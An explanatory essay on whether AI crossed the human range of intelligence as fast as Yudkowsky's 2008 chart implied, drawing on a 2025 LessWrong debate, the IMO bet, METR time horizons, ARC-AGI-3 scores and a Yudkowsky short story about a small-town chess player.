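In 2025 a user of the social network X wrote that the chart with a tiny gap between "village idiot" and "Einstein" had turned out to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, which he put down partly to "youthful idealism", but he defended the rest of his claim. He said that he had won the one clear bet his peers made against him on the subject, and that AI had crossed the gap in less than 7 per cent of its 75-year history. By his account, machines had arguably reached the low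 end only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, took this up on LessWrong. He had long considered the chart the most obvious case of Yudkowsky and his allies being badly wrong about AI, and he complained that they had never publicly addressed it. Adam Scholl, another participant, had understood the 2008 essay to be about how far intelligence could extend above the human level, and he didn't see what recent AI had to do with that. Shlegeris accepted the point and called his own reading sloppy. But Yudkowsky told him he had nothing to take back. Yudkowsky said the mistake was about how long AI would take to get from apparently "village idiot" level to apparently "Einstein" level, and that he hadn't been referring to how far intelligence could extend above humans.

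The concession is about how long AI takes to cross the range of human intelligence. Yudkowsky can still believe that human brains are nearly identical in design and that far better minds are possible.

How wrong Yudkowsky was depends on what he had predicted. Shlegeris, who once worked at Yudkowsky's institute, had understood him to be claiming that AI would go from almost useless for intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had defined "fast" as weeks or hours rather than years or decades. One participant had a looser standard, and would still call the curve nearly vertical if crossing the human range took another ten years, two theoretical breakthroughs and a slump in AI research.

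Scholl also pointed out that the old debates about takeoff were mostly about AI far more advanced than anything available in 2025. That is a fair defence of the forecast that a self-improving AI will advance explosively, which nobody has yet been able to test. But it doesn't defend the prediction that AI would cross the human range in a month, because that prediction was about the human range itself.

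### Seven per cent of 75 years

Seven per cent of 75 years is five and a quarter years. That is roughly the time from GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, to Yudkowsky's message. If the low end dates from o1 instead, the share is far smaller. It also depends on when AI reaches the high end, which it hadn't done in 2025 by Yudkowsky's or anyone else's account. The table gives the crossing as a share of all the time since 1950, with 2030 and 2040 as hypothetical finishing dates:

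| Low end reached with | Crossing so far, August 2025 | Crossing so far, November 2026 | High end reached at the end of 2030 | High end reached at the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (June 2020) | 6.8% | 8.3% | 13% | 23% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.2% | 4.7% | 10% | 20% |
| o1 (December 2024) | 0.9% | 2.5% | 7% | 18% |

These figures support Bostrom's claim, since even in the case least favourable to it, AI would have taken more than three times as long to reach the low end of the human range as to cross it. Yudkowsky's figure of one month is too short in every row, since 23 months passed between o1 and November 2026.

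Measuring progress in calendar time favours the narrow view, however. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the computing power used to train a leading model grows 4.5-fold a year, or about 1,800-fold in five years. At that rate, the last five years make up 7 per cent of the time but account for more than 99.9 per cent of all the computing power ever used to train such models.

### The bet

Yudkowsky didn't say which bet he had won, but it was almost certainly one with Paul Christiano about whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The two had argued about this in November 2021, and Christiano recorded their forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano put the probability below 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent.

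In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's problems. According to the announcement, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

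The two forecasters staked their credibility on the outcome. Someone who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, because he gave an AI winning gold twice the probability (16% versus 8%). If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only a factor of 92/84, or about 1.1. Christiano later added that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully, so it would be reasonable not to update much.

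The bet was about when a machine would win a gold medal at the Olympiad, not how long machines would take to cross the human range. Everyone who competes there is far better at mathematics than most adults, so a gold medal doesn't show how long machines took to improve from the low end of that range. Still, Christiano had expected gradual progress, and a machine got near the top sooner than he thought likely. He had written in advance that losing might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, but had also warned that the result would have little bearing on deep facts about intelligence.

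### Why the climb took years

One participant in the 2025 discussion thought the chart had always been wrong, regardless of language models, because people with similar brains perform very differently. This is Grace's argument, and if it is right, AI should move slowly through the human range in most tasks.

Another participant, Thane Ruthenis, attributed the models' slow progress through the human range to the way developers train them. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict huge amounts of human text. Text by ordinary people is easy to collect from the internet, so a model goes from random output to something like ordinary human ability within a single training run. Nobody has a comparable amount of text that records how outstanding people think, so researchers have to find better data or a new method for each advance past the ordinary level. If so, progress slows in the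 human range because the models imitate humans, and a machine that learned in some other way might not slow down there at all, as AlphaZero didn't in chess.

Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris, replied that he saw no such slowdown, and that measured progress had been smooth and, if anything, faster after GPT-4. Someone else in the discussion observed that the two may have been describing the same growth over different periods. If ability rises by one step for every tenfold increase in computing power, it rises two steps in the last 99 days of a 100-day training run at constant speed. Developers who increase computing power 4.5-fold a year need about three years to achieve the same rise from one model to the next.

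Another explanation is that the models make up for modest intelligence with enormous knowledge, including knowledge of how people usually solve problems. The participant who proposed this measured intelligence by how many examples a learner needs. A person improves much more from 1,000 games of chess than a program does, and a language model reads far more text than anyone could in a lifetime. If extra knowledge raises performance less than extra intelligence would, a machine that relies on knowledge will cross the human range slowly, even if the differences between human brains are tiny.

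Critics answered that developers have rarely tried to make programs learn from few games, since a program can easily generate more by playing itself. Game-playing networks are also perhaps 100 times smaller than language models, which by rough estimates are themselves 10 to 100 times smaller than a human brain. Larger networks generally need less data to learn. The participant who had proposed the explanation began to doubt it too, and wondered whether intelligence might simply be knowledge of how to solve problems.

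The remaining possibility is that current models have no position on the human scale, because they are far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. One participant asked whether any model could do a whole job, unsupervised, as well as the worst people in the profession. The participant guessed that a model could do this in therapy and tutoring but not in many other jobs, even where AI was better at most of the separate tasks. If AI hasn't reached the low end of the human range in this sense, it hasn't started to cross that range, and we can't use the years since GPT-3 to estimate how long the crossing will take.

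Language models are also a new example of small design distance. The best and the mediocre ones share most of their architecture and training, and differ in what Yudkowsky would call engine tweaks. One participant counted this in Yudkowsky's favour, with Meta's Llama 4 as the "village idiot" and GPT-5 as "Einstein". But it supports Grace's side at least as well, because Meta had a model of nearly the same design and a great deal of money, and still did not find it easy to match GPT-5.

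### Longer tasks

The imitation explanation, in its simplest form, predicts that progress slowed once models reached an ordinary human level. METR's time horizons, which measure tasks by the time a skilled person needs, offer a way to check. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these figures for a 50 per cent success rate, and the last column follows from them:

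| Model | Released | Time horizon | Months per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 |

The doubling time got shorter, including after o1, which Yudkowsky named as a possible low end. This counts against the simple version of the imitation story but doesn't refute Ruthenis, who claimed only that the later progress would need new research. That progress did involve a lot of new research.

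The estimate in the last row is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which would put the doubling time anywhere from about one to eight months. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR had few tasks left that were hard enough to find its limit.

The figures are also much lower when the models have to be reliable. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, about the same as for older models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that unreliability is the central weakness of these systems and that a 50 per cent standard does not account for it. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks are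 unlike real work because a computer marks every answer, nobody else is involved, and few tasks penalise mistakes.

Data from OpenAI and Google suggest that this matters a great deal. Both companies have published how often their models succeed at their own staff's tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the models reach 80 per cent success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for vague requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

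Some of that gap arises because METR bases its task lengths on the time taken by skilled programmers in general, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. Correcting for this would still leave a gap of a factor of three or four. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies, so the gap was widening.

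None of this directly measures the human range. METR's time horizon is good evidence of how fast AI is improving, but it is based on how long tasks take a skilled person and doesn't show how many doublings separate a poor programmer from a brilliant one. At the recent rate on benchmarks, AI would cross a gap of three doublings in about a year and a gap of thirty in about ten years.

### Whether progress is speeding up

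The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen quickly too. Naam reports a rule of thumb that a five-point rise on the index corresponds to one doubling of METR's 80 per cent horizon. GPT-5 scores 20 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 14 months earlier, and by this rule that gap would imply four doublings. Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, caused alarm when METR's chart put it at around 16 hours, but Marcus notes that it was close to the existing trend on the Epoch index.

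Newer evidence points to some acceleration, at least at one company. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, mostly to assist human researchers.

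Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic, which had the right to censor the report, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR warned that the index behind the estimate covers easily verified tasks, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam thinks part of the speed-up was Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and cites two economists who attribute much of the speed-up to higher spending.

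The report surprised people who knew the field well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

However, a doubled pace is still far slower than the original forecast. If the rest of the human range would have taken ten years at the old speed, it would now take five. Crossing it in a month would require 120 times the old speed. Yudkowsky thought that feedback of this kind keeps growing, and METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, although it had little confidence in this.

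### Unfamiliar puzzles and open problems

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games designed to measure how efficiently a player learns something new. Memorised facts should help little in these games, so they are a good test of the idea that models substitute knowledge for intelligence. At first the results strongly supported that idea. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50 per cent.

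In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and lets it carry notes forward. With another harness, which Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes as proprietary and closed to rival developers, the same model scored 99.9 per cent and used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

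The benchmark doesn't measure how long AI takes to cross the human range, because it doesn't show where the least and most able people would score. The rise from almost nothing to most of the available points in six months looks a lot like Yudkowsky's arrow, but the foundation built the test from problems that models of the day couldn't solve, so it leaves out the years in which AI was improving at easier puzzles.

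The harness also makes the leap harder to interpret. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its score when it could keep its previous reasoning and condense its history once it grew too long. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. Some of the earlier failure was therefore due to forgetting.

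The September result challenges the knowledge explanation but doesn't necessarily refute it. A model that learns a new game in fewer moves than people need is not slow to learn. But it acquired that skill through more training than any human could complete. The explanation survives if that training counts as part of the learning, but not if only the new game counts.

These systems' abilities are uneven. OpenAI states that GPT-5.6 Sol, which did badly at the puzzle games, has proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem that professional mathematicians had failed to settle since the 1970s. The conjecture says that in any network where no single link holds two parts together, there is a collection of closed loops that uses every link exactly twice.

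This is also the best recent case for a fast crossing. One participant in the 2025 discussion said that the best models barely reasoned until December 2024, and that eight months later two of them had performed at gold-medal level at the Olympiad. OpenAI reported the proof of the conjecture about a year after that. The whole advance took less than two years, which is much faster than chess programs but still about twenty times as long as a month. Mathematics may be unusually favourable to machines, since a program can check many proofs automatically and so practise without a human teacher. Solving one conjecture also doesn't make a model the equal of a great mathematician, who has to decide which questions are worth asking as well.

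### Where models fall behind

Models can perform both above and below the human level on a single task. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt and looked for the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and models achieve equal improvements.

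A model was better value than a person for budgets below its horizon, and the person was better value above it. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, while the later GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved the speed by about 1 and 1.5 per cent respectively. Whether such a model has reached human level at this task therefore depends on the budget.

AI's abilities are uneven, so it crosses the human range at different times on different tasks, and people can't agree on when it reached the low end. Someone who judges by conversation might choose GPT-3 or GPT-4, someone who judges by reasoning might choose o1, and an employer who wants an unsupervised worker might say it hasn't happened yet. The 7 per cent share is uncertain for the same reason at both ends of the range.

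The evidence fits a mixture of the explanations better than any one of them. Time horizons kept lengthening past the ordinary human level, so imitating people can't have strictly limited models to that level. The puzzle scores rose too fast for the human range to be equally wide in every task. Models do far worse at real office work than on benchmarks, which we would expect if the human range is wide, but also if models aren't on the human scale. The speed of progress alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, because spending on AI grew so much over the same years.

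### The top tier of a small town

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a short story, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. Its main character, Mr. Humman, plays chess in a small American town and believes he belongs to the "top tier", where no player can really be better than another. When an International Master visits, Humman gives himself a 40 per cent chance of winning. A young woman named Tessa looks up the rating he would need and finds that it is about 2330, against the visitor's 2400. (Under the Elo formula, a 70-point gap does correspond to odds of 60 to 40.) Humman loses badly, decides luck settled the game, and proposes that he and the Master team up to cover each other's weaknesses.

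He mistakes the part of the scale he can see for the whole scale. He can admit that the Master is faster, because he can see the speed, but he can't see that the Master's moves are better, because recognising a better move takes some of the skill he lacks. Later he makes the same argument about minds in general, insisting that humans are already at the top and that no machine could be truly smarter.

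Tests of AI have a similar limitation. METR's tasks are poor at distinguishing between models that solve nearly all of them, just as Humman can't distinguish between players who are all far better than he is.

The story also contains a reply to people who reject any single scale. Humman objects that players have different strengths, so one number can't describe them. Tessa asks him to imagine every possible chess position with an arrow showing which of two players would probably choose the better move. If nine in ten arrows point the same way, one player is simply better, and the rating will predict the results. This is a good defence of ratings in chess and of rough comparisons between a person and a squirrel. It works less well for a person and a language model of 2026, because many of the arrows still point in opposite directions.

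Tessa's case for superhuman machines relies on differences between people. She tells Humman that he isn't the equal of the mathematician John von Neumann, and that he should conclude from this alone that he hasn't reached the limit of possible minds. The gap between von Neumann and a machine could be much wider. In the 2008 diagram, Yudkowsky placed the low and high ends of the human range almost together, which made the space above them look vast. But in the story, he needs the gap between an ordinary person and a genius to be large enough for Humman to notice.
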